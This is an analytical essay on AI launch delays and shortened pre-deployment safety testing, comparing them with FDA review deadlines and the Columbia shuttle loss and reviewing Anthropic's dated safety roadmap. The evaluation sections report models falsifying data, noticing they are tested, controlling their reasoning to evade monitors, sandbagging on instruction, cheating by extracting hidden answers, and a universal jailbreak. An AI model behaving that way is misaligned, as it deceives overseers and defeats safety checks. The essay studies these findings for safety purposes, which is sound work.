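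Smaller models can fill the gap while a flagship is late, so a customer who wants a better model every few weeks may not notice the delay. Google released four models in its small, fast Flash line between May and early September while 3.5 Pro remained unreleased. *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) reported plans for Grok 4.6 around 7 August and a larger Grok 4.7 a few weeks later. By December, Grok 4.8 was in beta.

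Heavier coverage of late models makes lateness look more common than it is, while renaming and cutting features make it look rarer, and no one can calculate the net effect. The list shows that delays of many months happen at several leading companies, but forecasters can't use it as a reference class.

### Technical slips, commercial holds and safety holds

A model may miss its release date because it isn't good enough yet, because the company would rather wait for business reasons, or because the company thinks releasing it would be dangerous. The best way to tell these apart is to look at what changed between the missed date and the release. In a technical slip, engineers retrain or replace the model. In a commercial hold, the company holds back a finished model while prices, computing capacity or the competition change. In a safety hold, the company holds back a model that would otherwise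 be ready until it has a test result or a safeguard.

Behemoth's delay appears to have been technical, since engineers reportedly struggled to make the model much better than earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Opus is the best candidate for a model held back for commercial reasons. Anthropic had promised it for 2024 and then removed it from its developer documentation. One press report said the company had finished training the model but thought releasing it made little economic sense.

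OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in July 2026 is an unusually clear safety hold, because the company disclosed the incident that caused it, the dates and the new restrictions. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is also fairly clear, because the company announced the delay and its purpose in advance, and a safety reason is more convincing when given before a deadline than after it.

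Most delays are harder to classify because several factors may contribute, as with Gemini 3.5 Pro. 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, drew on ten current and former employees. Google had updated the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, but the results were disappointing. It also had to satisfy many internal stakeholders and fit the model into products such as Search and YouTube, and it was discussing the model's capabilities and safety standards with the American government.

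Shao adds a commercial reason. Google had said that its computing supply was constrained, and the Flash models were cheaper to modify and popular with customers. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded several versions of 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash. This is strong evidence of a technical slip, but the standard for improvement is partly commercial, since a large model that works well may not be worth selling if it is only slightly better than a small one.

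The same overlap makes DeepSeek's delay ambiguous. Jordamøn suggests either that V4 was behind schedule or that DeepSeek was watching its rivals' releases and adjusting in response. Both could be true, because a technical delay can have a commercial cause. If a competitor launches a stronger model in February, a model that was good enough in January no longer is, and its developer may send it back for more training.

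Google may also have briefly held back its replacement model for safety. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported on 30 September that access would begin with a small group of testers working on cyber defence and widen once Google was convinced the model was robust enough. General release came 13 days later. Perhaps 13 of the 105 days between the end of June and Argon's release were therefore for safety, but even that is uncertain, because a staged launch also suits a company that is short of computing power.

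Companies have reasons to blur the distinction between causes of delay. Holding a model back for safety sounds more responsible than having a training run fail, and a company that is waiting for a rival to move gains nothing by admitting it. Employees who talk to journalists may know only some of the reasons for a delay. An engineer, for example, will have seen the coding scores but probably not the correspondence with the government.

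The reason for a delay affects how much it helps safety. When a company holds back a finished model for commercial reasons, testers can keep working on it until release. During a technical delay, they may spend weeks testing a candidate that the company then discards, and have to start again on its replacement.

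## How a fixed launch date shortens safety testing

If the launch date is fixed, each week of slippage takes a week out of the evaluation window. In the hypothetical project, training ends in week 25 instead of week 20, so a launch in week 28 leaves the testers three weeks instead of the planned eight.

A modest delay in training can take away most of the testing time. Here the plan allowed two and a half times as long for training as for testing, so when training ran over by 25%, testing time shrank by 62.5%. A 40% overrun would have left no time for testing.

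Developers postpone many launches, and testing then loses only the difference between the training delay and the launch delay. If late training has left three weeks for testing, postponing the launch by two weeks gives testers five. Testing can also lose time when training finishes on schedule. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic, after disclosing security breaches on 30 July, said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems. If the launch date is fixed, a pause in testing shortens it as much as an equally long delay in training would.

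Testing for dangers that arise inside the company needs to finish before staff start using the model. If engineers start using the hypothetical model in week 25, nobody has had any time to test the finished version for those dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one remedy. Astra models must now pass alignment tests, and then a period of restricted use, before most staff can use them as coding agents.

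### What the lost weeks would have found

A simple formula gives a feel for the loss. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and the testers have the same chance of finding it in the next week however long they have already searched. Then

P(found by t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

where t is the time spent searching and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the average time it takes to find that flaw.

| Time spent testing | Easy flaw (τ = 1 week) | Moderate flaw (τ = 8 weeks) | Hard flaw (τ = 40 weeks) |
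|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 63% | 12% | 2% |
| 3 weeks | 95% | 31% | 7% |
| 8 weeks | Over 99% | 63% | 18% |

Cutting testing from eight weeks to three halves the chance of finding the flaw that is moderately hard to detect. Testers will almost certainly still find the easy one, and they will probably miss the hard one on either schedule.

A shorter test also makes a clean result less informative. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the model has a moderate flaw at 50%. If eight weeks of tests find nothing, that chance falls to 27%. It falls only to 41% after three weeks of clean results, and to 47% after one week.

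These figures are illustrative, since there is no published value of τ for any real flaw in a frontier model. The formula also leaves out things that matter in practice, such as testers working in parallel. Two equally good teams searching independently would halve τ to four weeks, which raises the chance of finding the flaw within three weeks from 31% to 53%. To get back to the original 63%, the developer would have to search about 2.7 times as fast as one team.

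Short testing windows are worse than the formula predicts because it leaves out setup time. Suppose testers need two weeks to connect their tools to the new model and fix faults in the tests, regardless of the window's length. That leaves six weeks of searching in an eight-week window and one in a three-week window, so the chances of finding a flaw are 53% and 12%. If engineers then need two weeks to fix a flaw and check the fix, a flaw found ten days before a fixed launch will still be there on launch day. With both delays, testers have four weeks in the eight-week window to find flaws that can be fixed before launch, and no time to do so in the three-week window.

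Testers try the most likely problems first, so they probably find more flaws in the first week than in a later one. A given set of tests will also miss some flaws no matter how long it runs.

### OpenAI's testing times from GPT-4 to o3

The best-known examples of shrinking test times all come from OpenAI, and they are now between one and a half and four years old.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 after about six months of testing. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person familiar with those tests who said they revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. At that pace, three weeks of testing would have missed them. But one case doesn't show how long such discoveries usually take, and someone arguing for longer tests is likely to remember a late one. It is also unclear how much of the six months any one tester had.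 In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen quotes OpenAI as saying that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but found no figure for how long they had access.

The clearest case of a launch date shortening safety work is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. According to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the date, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers completed them in one week.

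A representative of the team that ran the tests said one week was enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to work. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

The team had prepared for the short testing window in ways that probably helped. It held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start when the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. This moved setup out of the testing window. In April, the team also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed what the company released without moving the date, an option that many longer tests do not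 offer. But the team warned the advisory group that reviews the results to expect little time for analysis.

The story doesn't report that GPT-4o's training ran late, so OpenAI may have planned a short testing window from the start. Nearly all the evidence on testing times is ambiguous in this way, because developers don't publish how long they originally planned to test.

In April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) brought the subject to wider attention. Eight people told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One of the models was o3, which came out later that month.

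Some outside testers had more than "just days." OpenAI's system card for o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini gives 15 days for outside testing, and METR wrote of three weeks, which it still thought was short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had tried the model only with simple supporting software and expected more effort to bring out better performance.

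OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous a model could become if someone fine-tuned it (trained it further) for a harmful purpose. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. This claim is more worrying than the number of days allowed for testing. These tests require special data and outside experts, and that preparation makes them natural ones to drop when time is short.

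OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

### How long outside testers have now

The table shows how long outside groups had to test models before launch in 2025 and 2026. Apollo Research tests models for deception, SecureBio works on biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body. Most of the figures up to April 2026 come from a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and only spot-checked. The list quotes system cards and testers' reports.

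| Model and launch | Tester | Time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | No details |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | No details |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint arrived four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Early snapshot (AISI) |
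| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | First checkpoint arrived on 4 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | No details |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | No details |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No figure | Final checkpoint |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Near-final version |
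| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None before launch | – |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing is appropriate for most types of severe risk and most test methods. The longest known testing period, METR's for GPT-5, was shorter than that.

These times don't show a steady decline, partly because the testers and their methods differ so much. The record is also incomplete, because miclchen left out every evaluation with no published duration and some launches had no published outside evaluation of a given kind. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no model evaluation done with a developer between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, a period in which Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all came out.

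Outside testers do only a small part of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, says the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Its staff may have had access to the model for much longer than any outsider, but developers rarely publish these access times.

Testers' remarks make it fairly clear that time limited what they could learn. In September 2024, METR had six days with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. METR found that the model did no better than existing public models but "could not confidently upper-bound" what it could do. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and gave no formal assessment, saying it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Declining to give an assessment may do less harm than rushing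 out a reassuring one.

Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra are the most detailed recent example. Apollo had three days, and for two of them it could see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. It found little misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo believes this was not substantial evidence either way, because time was limited and Astra often mentioned that it was being evaluated. The formula leads to much the same conclusion about a clean result after a short test.

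AISI tested how hard it would be to monitor Astra. It found that the model could solve much harder maths problems than its predecessor without writing out its reasoning, and could control what its written reasoning contained in 93% of samples, up from 48%. Both abilities might help a model evade monitoring. But AISI couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it didn't find out whether Astra could do so. It also noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

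The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI also delayed Astra, announcing on 7 August 2026 that it feared hackers could use the model. OpenAI released it 27 days later, on 3 September. OpenAI doesn't explain why Apollo had only three days to test it. Perhaps a near-final version existed only near the end, or OpenAI needed the time to build safeguards. A later launch gives more time only to testers who already have the model. Similarly, GPT-4.5 came out 242 days after the first reported date for Orion, yet METR received a checkpoint only a week before release.

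Anthropic declined to give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The decision probably had little to do with schedules. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that similar American organisations did get access. Ticong points out that AISI can still find problems after a launch, but by then it is too late for the developer to change the safeguards before release. Anthropic had made such changes in response to AISI's earlier findings.

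All these accounts went through the developers before publication. OpenAI's contracts require outside testers to get its written approval before publishing work on unreleased models (OpenAI, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says that OpenAI's review didn't change the report's conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. Testers may therefore have had more complaints about their access than they have published.

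Some outside testing now has no launch date to meet. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The testers found new weaknesses in both exercises. Training delays don't shorten such testing, but it can't show whether a model about to be released is safe.

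### Testing before the model is finished

Developers can lengthen the evaluation window by giving testers a checkpoint before training ends. In the hypothetical project, a checkpoint from week 21 would give the testers seven weeks before launch instead of three.

Whether testing an early checkpoint helps depends on how much the model changes afterwards. With a τ of eight weeks, testers find 58% of the checkpoint's flaws in seven weeks. If 75% of the finished model's flaws are already present in week 21, they find 44% of the total, compared with 31% if they waited and spent three weeks testing the finished model. If fewer than about 54% are already present, waiting is better. These shares are invented. Testing both versions is usually best, because a checkpoint also gives testers time to get their tools working.

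A former OpenAI technical employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the model the company releases. The Decoder reports OpenAI's response that the two were nearly identical. Outsiders can't check that claim without both versions. It is also more plausible for a model's knowledge than for its behavior. A model that can explain how to grow a virus will very probably still be able to four weeks later, but developers often use the last weeks of post-training to work on refusals and honesty.

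Safeguards around the model may change even later. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards on many different requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that its outside testers confirmed the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

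Developers seem to be moving towards testing later versions, though the evidence is thin. METR had only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it had the final one, along with a version with OpenAI's safeguards removed. Anthropic says it ran the evaluations in its September system card on the final snapshots unless it states otherwise, while its outside testers received various versions. Testing the final version removes the doubt about late changes, but that version doesn't exist until training is over. If a developer insists on testing it and keeps its launch date, any delay in training shortens testing by the same amount.

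### Whether automation makes up the time

OpenAI's argument that automated tests need less time deserves serious consideration. Testers in 2023 did much of their work by typing prompts and reading the answers. Testers can now start thousands of runs at once, so six months of manual work is hardly a fair standard for them.

Automation let Apollo test Astra extensively in three days. In one task, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Apollo ran the model 10,000 times and caught it falsifying data in 17 runs. At that rate, a tester who did only 100 runs would have had a 16% chance of seeing even one case. Apollo found no falsified data in another 20,000 runs in which the prompts explained the harm that false data would cause. OpenAI's own staff replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, more than any team could read by hand in a few weeks. An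 automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for the older model.

So if a test already exists, automation can easily provide the 2.7-fold speed-up the hypothetical developer needs. It is well suited to attacking safeguards repeatedly, and Anthropic has compared automated red-teaming with human effort on this kind of work.

Testing is harder to speed up when the tests still have to be designed. Apollo gave up on a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because designing the experiments, rather than running them, would have taken too long. For Astra, AISI built a new test after other models had attacked real open-source software, and it was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the results. If two weeks of a three-week window go to work that can't be sped up, automation has to make the search six times as fast to find in the remaining week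 what the original eight-week schedule would have found in six.

Running a test more times doesn't remove bias. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, 10,000 runs will give a precise measure of its behaviour under suspicion but little evidence of how it behaves with customers. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. There is no sign that Astra does this without instructions, but an automated test can measure what a model can do only if the model tries.

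METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into a different problem because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. An extra month with the same tasks would probably not have helped, because they no longer measured the model's ability reliably. METR added that testing before release can't establish whether models are learning to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitors, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

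Extra weeks of testing help most when testers can use them to design new experiments or check repairs, and least when they only repeat old tests. A developer could measure the value of extra time by letting its testers continue for two months after a launch, using the same methods and the same version of the model, and publishing what the shorter test had missed. Researchers have done something similar for drugs by studying problems that emerged after approvals made close to a deadline, but no AI developer appears to have published a comparable count.

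## What review deadlines did in drug approval and spaceflight

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no firm deadline for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. That year Congress passed a law that let the agency charge drug companies fees and gave it target dates in return. The target was six months for priority drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments, and twelve months for other drugs. Congress cut the twelve-month target to ten in 1997.

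KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drugs by these dates, though no law requires it to. Missing that goal could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. The deadlines created something close to a natural experiment. Researchers could compare reviews with and without a deadline, and drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved at other times.

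### Approvals bunch before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals clustered in the last two months before a review deadline, and that drugs approved in those months later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

There is strong evidence that FDA drug approvals pile up at review deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, followed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month if it hadn't already done so. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four. By month eight, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold from its peak. Before 1992, approval had been less likely in month six than in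 month four or month eight. For other drugs, the peak moved from month twelve to month ten when Congress moved the deadline, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak.

FDA officials didn't dispute that drug approvals bunched near their review deadlines. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline.

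### The dispute over safety

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. When the event is rare, an odds ratio of 3 means it is roughly three times as likely in the first group as in the second.

For drugs approved close to the deadline, the 2008 study originally reported odds ratios of 5.5 for withdrawal for safety reasons, 4.4 for a new black-box warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and 3.3 for the maker discontinuing a dosage form, such as one strength of tablet. The FDA said it couldn't replicate the figures. Daniel Carpenter then acknowledged mistakes the agency had found, but said the FDA's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

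In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a black-box warning or a withdrawal), compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original percentages were 14% and 3%, so the correction lowers the combined odds ratio from about 5.3 to about 3.4.

The FDA also published its own counts for 314 drugs, 88 of them approved at the deadline. Five of the 88 were withdrawn (5.7%), compared with six of the other 226 (2.7%). Ten of the 88 received new boxed warnings (11.4%), compared with 19 of the others (8.4%). The table below shows the odds ratios calculated from these counts alongside the published estimates.

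| Later problem | 2008 study, before correction | FDA's counts | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety withdrawal | 5.5 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 3.3 | – | 1.5 |

The two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about the drugs approved at other times. Carpenter's corrected percentages imply about 13 drugs with safety problems in the deadline group and about 11 in the other group. The FDA's counts for the deadline group are compatible with that, but the FDA found 19 new warnings in the other group, before counting withdrawals. With numbers this small, reclassifying a few drugs can make a large effect appear or disappear.

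Neither difference in the FDA's table is statistically significant (p = 0.19 for withdrawals and 0.395 for warnings), but the table also covers too few drugs to rule out a serious effect. If the true withdrawal rates were 5.7% and 2.7%, researchers would need roughly 700 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The FDA's count also stopped at the end of 2007, only two years after the last approvals. A JAMA study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that only half of new black-box warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

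The 2012 paper covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease treated, the year, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. Drugs approved near the deadline still had significantly more withdrawals, black-box warnings and safety alerts, but not significantly more discontinued dosage forms. The estimates are very imprecise, and based on the paper's standard errors, the odds ratio for withdrawals could be from about 1.5 to 32.

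In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data set contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables, which are factors that affect both when a drug is approved and how safe it proves. For example, reviewers may take longer over drugs whose safety is doubtful. More of those drugs would then reach the deadline, and they would cause more harm even if nobody had rushed. After cleaning the data and adding such variables, Schick and colleagues found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

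Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Carpenter was defending his own finding, and Lanthier and Nardinelli had already challenged the 2008 study in the FDA's dispute with him. Deadlines certainly changed when the FDA approved drugs. They may also have made approvals less safe, since even the FDA's counts tend to support this, but the American deadline data aren't enough to establish it.

### Rushing without a formal deadline

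Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid some of these problems by studying dates that no law had set. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major holidays. They jumped in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

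The drugs approved in these surges had significantly more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators were saving their hardest cases for December, but the drugs approved then were no more novel than others. Companies also didn't seem to be timing their applications to get a December review. The researchers suggest that officials were trying to finish pending reviews before the year ended. December surges were larger in years when approvals had been running low, and the drugs approved in those years' surges had even more adverse effects.

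The safety measure is also flawed, since a popular drug will collect more reports just because more people take it. More adverse effects also don't prove that a faster review did more harm than good. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hasty review might save lives overall, though it would still be odd to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to be ready in December.

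A rushed review can do harm even when approving the drug is the right decision. The FDA also decides the dose, the approved uses and the warnings, and reviewers usually settle the label at the end of the review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff were concerned that they had too little time for this final stage. The 2012 paper found that the agency consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. The paper also found weaker evidence that the agency consulted them least on drugs approved just before a deadline.

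### The space station date and the loss of Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and breached the heat protection on the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) discusses at length the launch date of a later shuttle flight, which was due to carry a component called Node 2 to the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. Managers considered the date realistic when they approved it in 2001. But the station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing support from the White House and Congress if it missed the date.

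By late summer 2002 several shuttle flights had slipped but the Node 2 date had not, so NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. To recover time, managers cut back some tests, ran more tasks in parallel and scheduled work over the holidays. Headquarters sent them a screen saver that counted down to the date. In December 2002 managers estimated that Node 2 would still be one to two months late, but they kept the target.

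In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster during another shuttle's launch. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required engineers to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead assigned an "action", a less serious classification, with a report on the cause due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA flew two missions without the analysis.

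Managers approved the first of those missions on weak evidence. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again. After the accident, the board found that foam had come off that area on seven of the 72 flights with good enough images, or about one in ten. While Columbia was in orbit, managers worried mostly about how the new foam strike would affect the schedule.

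### What the board concluded about the date

Senior NASA managers denied any undue pressure to meet the date, but the workforce described a good deal of it. The board concluded that the evidence supported the workforce.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board formally found that the importance of the schedule "may have begun to influence managers' decisions", including those about the October foam strike. Elsewhere it wrote more firmly that the date influenced many decisions before Columbia's launch. It did not conclude that the date caused the accident, or that managers would have grounded the shuttles given more time.

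The date can't explain why NASA first tolerated falling foam. Debris had damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and over the years managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, when the schedule had little slack left, managers declined for the first time to classify a known loss of foam from that part of the tank as an anomaly. The timing suggests that schedule pressure influenced the decision, but this is a single case. Managers also had another reason to launch on time, because a delay beyond early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit past its 180-day limit.

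The board called deadlines an important management tool but told NASA to evaluate them regularly, so that managers would recognise any extra risk they were taking to meet a date and decide whether it was acceptable.

### How far the comparison with AI reaches

The FDA, NASA and AI developers have all set a single date for work whose length nobody could know in advance. People notice a missed deadline immediately but may not discover a bad decision for years, if ever, so the pressure to finish on time falls hardest on the last steps. At the FDA, those were labels and outside advice. For an AI model with a short testing window, they are likely to be analyzing results and repairing safeguards.

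An AI launch date probably creates a stronger bias towards release than an FDA deadline, because the FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting a drug, while an AI company can meet a launch date only by launching something. The FDA is also a public regulator that doesn't sell drugs, whereas an AI company usually decides whether its own product is safe enough. NASA is a closer parallel, since the managers who judged the danger of the foam were also responsible for the schedule.

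A rushed AI release can be easier to correct than a rushed drug approval. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, and the FDA can do little more than change the warnings or withdraw it. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards within days. It can't do this for weights the public has already downloaded, and later safeguards can't undo a catastrophic first misuse.

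Because AI models change so often, the effect of a rushed test is also harder to measure. Researchers could follow a drug for years and count the warnings and withdrawals, but AI companies often update or replace a model within months, before slow harms can appear. There are also far fewer frontier models than drugs. If 314 drugs were too few to settle whether deadlines made approvals less safe, a few dozen AI launches won't be enough to answer the same question about models.

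## Promises due on a calendar date

The hypothetical developer's security upgrade is due in week 28, whatever happens to the model. Such a promise is attractive mainly because anyone can check it, often with just a calendar and the company's website. To judge a promise tied to a capability, an outsider needs to know what the model can do, and often only the developer knows that.

Dates may also help a company organise itself. Anthropic says that many of the dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap require people in different departments to work together. It hopes that a public list will act as a "forcing function", which makes people do work they might otherwise put off. A security team that needs two weeks of help from busy engineers is more likely to get it if the company has published a completion date.

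Deadlines do change when people work, as the bunching of FDA drug approvals showed. Anthropic's own example is weaker evidence. The company credits its earlier safety policy with getting its ASL-3 protections built. These guard against theft and misuse of models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and they were due when a model reached a certain level of ability, rather than on a set date. The example suggests that public promises can speed up safety work, but it doesn't show that dates do.

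The drawback is that someone has to choose the date before knowing how long the work will take or when the danger will arrive.

### Anthropic's roadmap since February 2026

Anthropic introduced the roadmap in the February 2026 policy that also removed its commitment to pause. It calls the roadmap's contents "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its progress openly. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives each former goal's old wording, its target date and the company's verdict. The table covers every goal since February, as the roadmap stood on 19 October 2026.

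| Goal | First target | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two by 2 April | Kept, or a day late |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March | Kept |
| Set a new data-retention goal or announce that there won't be one | Six weeks after the report | Announced on 5 May that there wouldn't be one | Kept |
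| Study extreme security practices (phase 1) | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | Rewritten, then mostly kept |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built, under a broader name | Kept |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Counted as fulfilled on 8 July | Kept, or up to a week late |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired on 19 October | Partly met, then dropped |
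| Build world-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 | Kept, 87 days early |
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | – | Open |
| Automate the investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | – | Open |
| Monitor all critical internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | – | Open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | – | Open |
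| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Scope widened on 19 October | Open |

Anthropic has closed eight of the thirteen goals and dropped only one outright. This is a much better record than that of frontier model launch dates, but several of the goals were easy. A company that promises to choose a project, write an internal report or make a decision can nearly always do so if it wants to. Anthropic's "highly confident" forecasts for the first two goals in the table therefore had little risk of being wrong.

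The published dates don't settle whether Anthropic met two of its goals on time. It gives 8 July as the day it considered the policy goal fulfilled by its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals. The framework may have been ready before 1 July, in which case only the announcement was late. A few days make no practical difference to safety here, but they show that a promise's completion date can be unclear even when its due date is exact.

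Data retention matters for safety because a company that keeps no record of what customers do with a model has trouble detecting misuse. After finishing the report for its data-retention goal, Anthropic decided to start a major project on the subject but set no date for it, because it thought "other internal processes" would keep the work moving well enough. That may be true, but outsiders can't see those processes.

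### Goals that Anthropic moved or retired

The security study is the clearest case of a date slipping. Anthropic wanted to learn how it would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The first phase was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, ten days before this phase was due, the company postponed it by 138 days so that staff could work on its broader security goal instead, which it said would do more for safety.

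The postponement was acceptable by Anthropic's own standard for changing goals, since the company gave a reason other than being unable to do the work. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a company couldn't finish something or chose to put the staff elsewhere, because almost any missed deadline is partly a decision about priorities.

In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the study. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments, which phase 1 didn't require, to measure how much extreme security would slow people down. But it hadn't focused on physical controls, which were part of the project's description. On the same day, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its broader security goal, which is due on 1 July 2027, so some of the missing work is now due nine months after the original date.

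The late study may still have been useful. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". If the prototypes led to that change, they did more for security than an inventory delivered on time would have.

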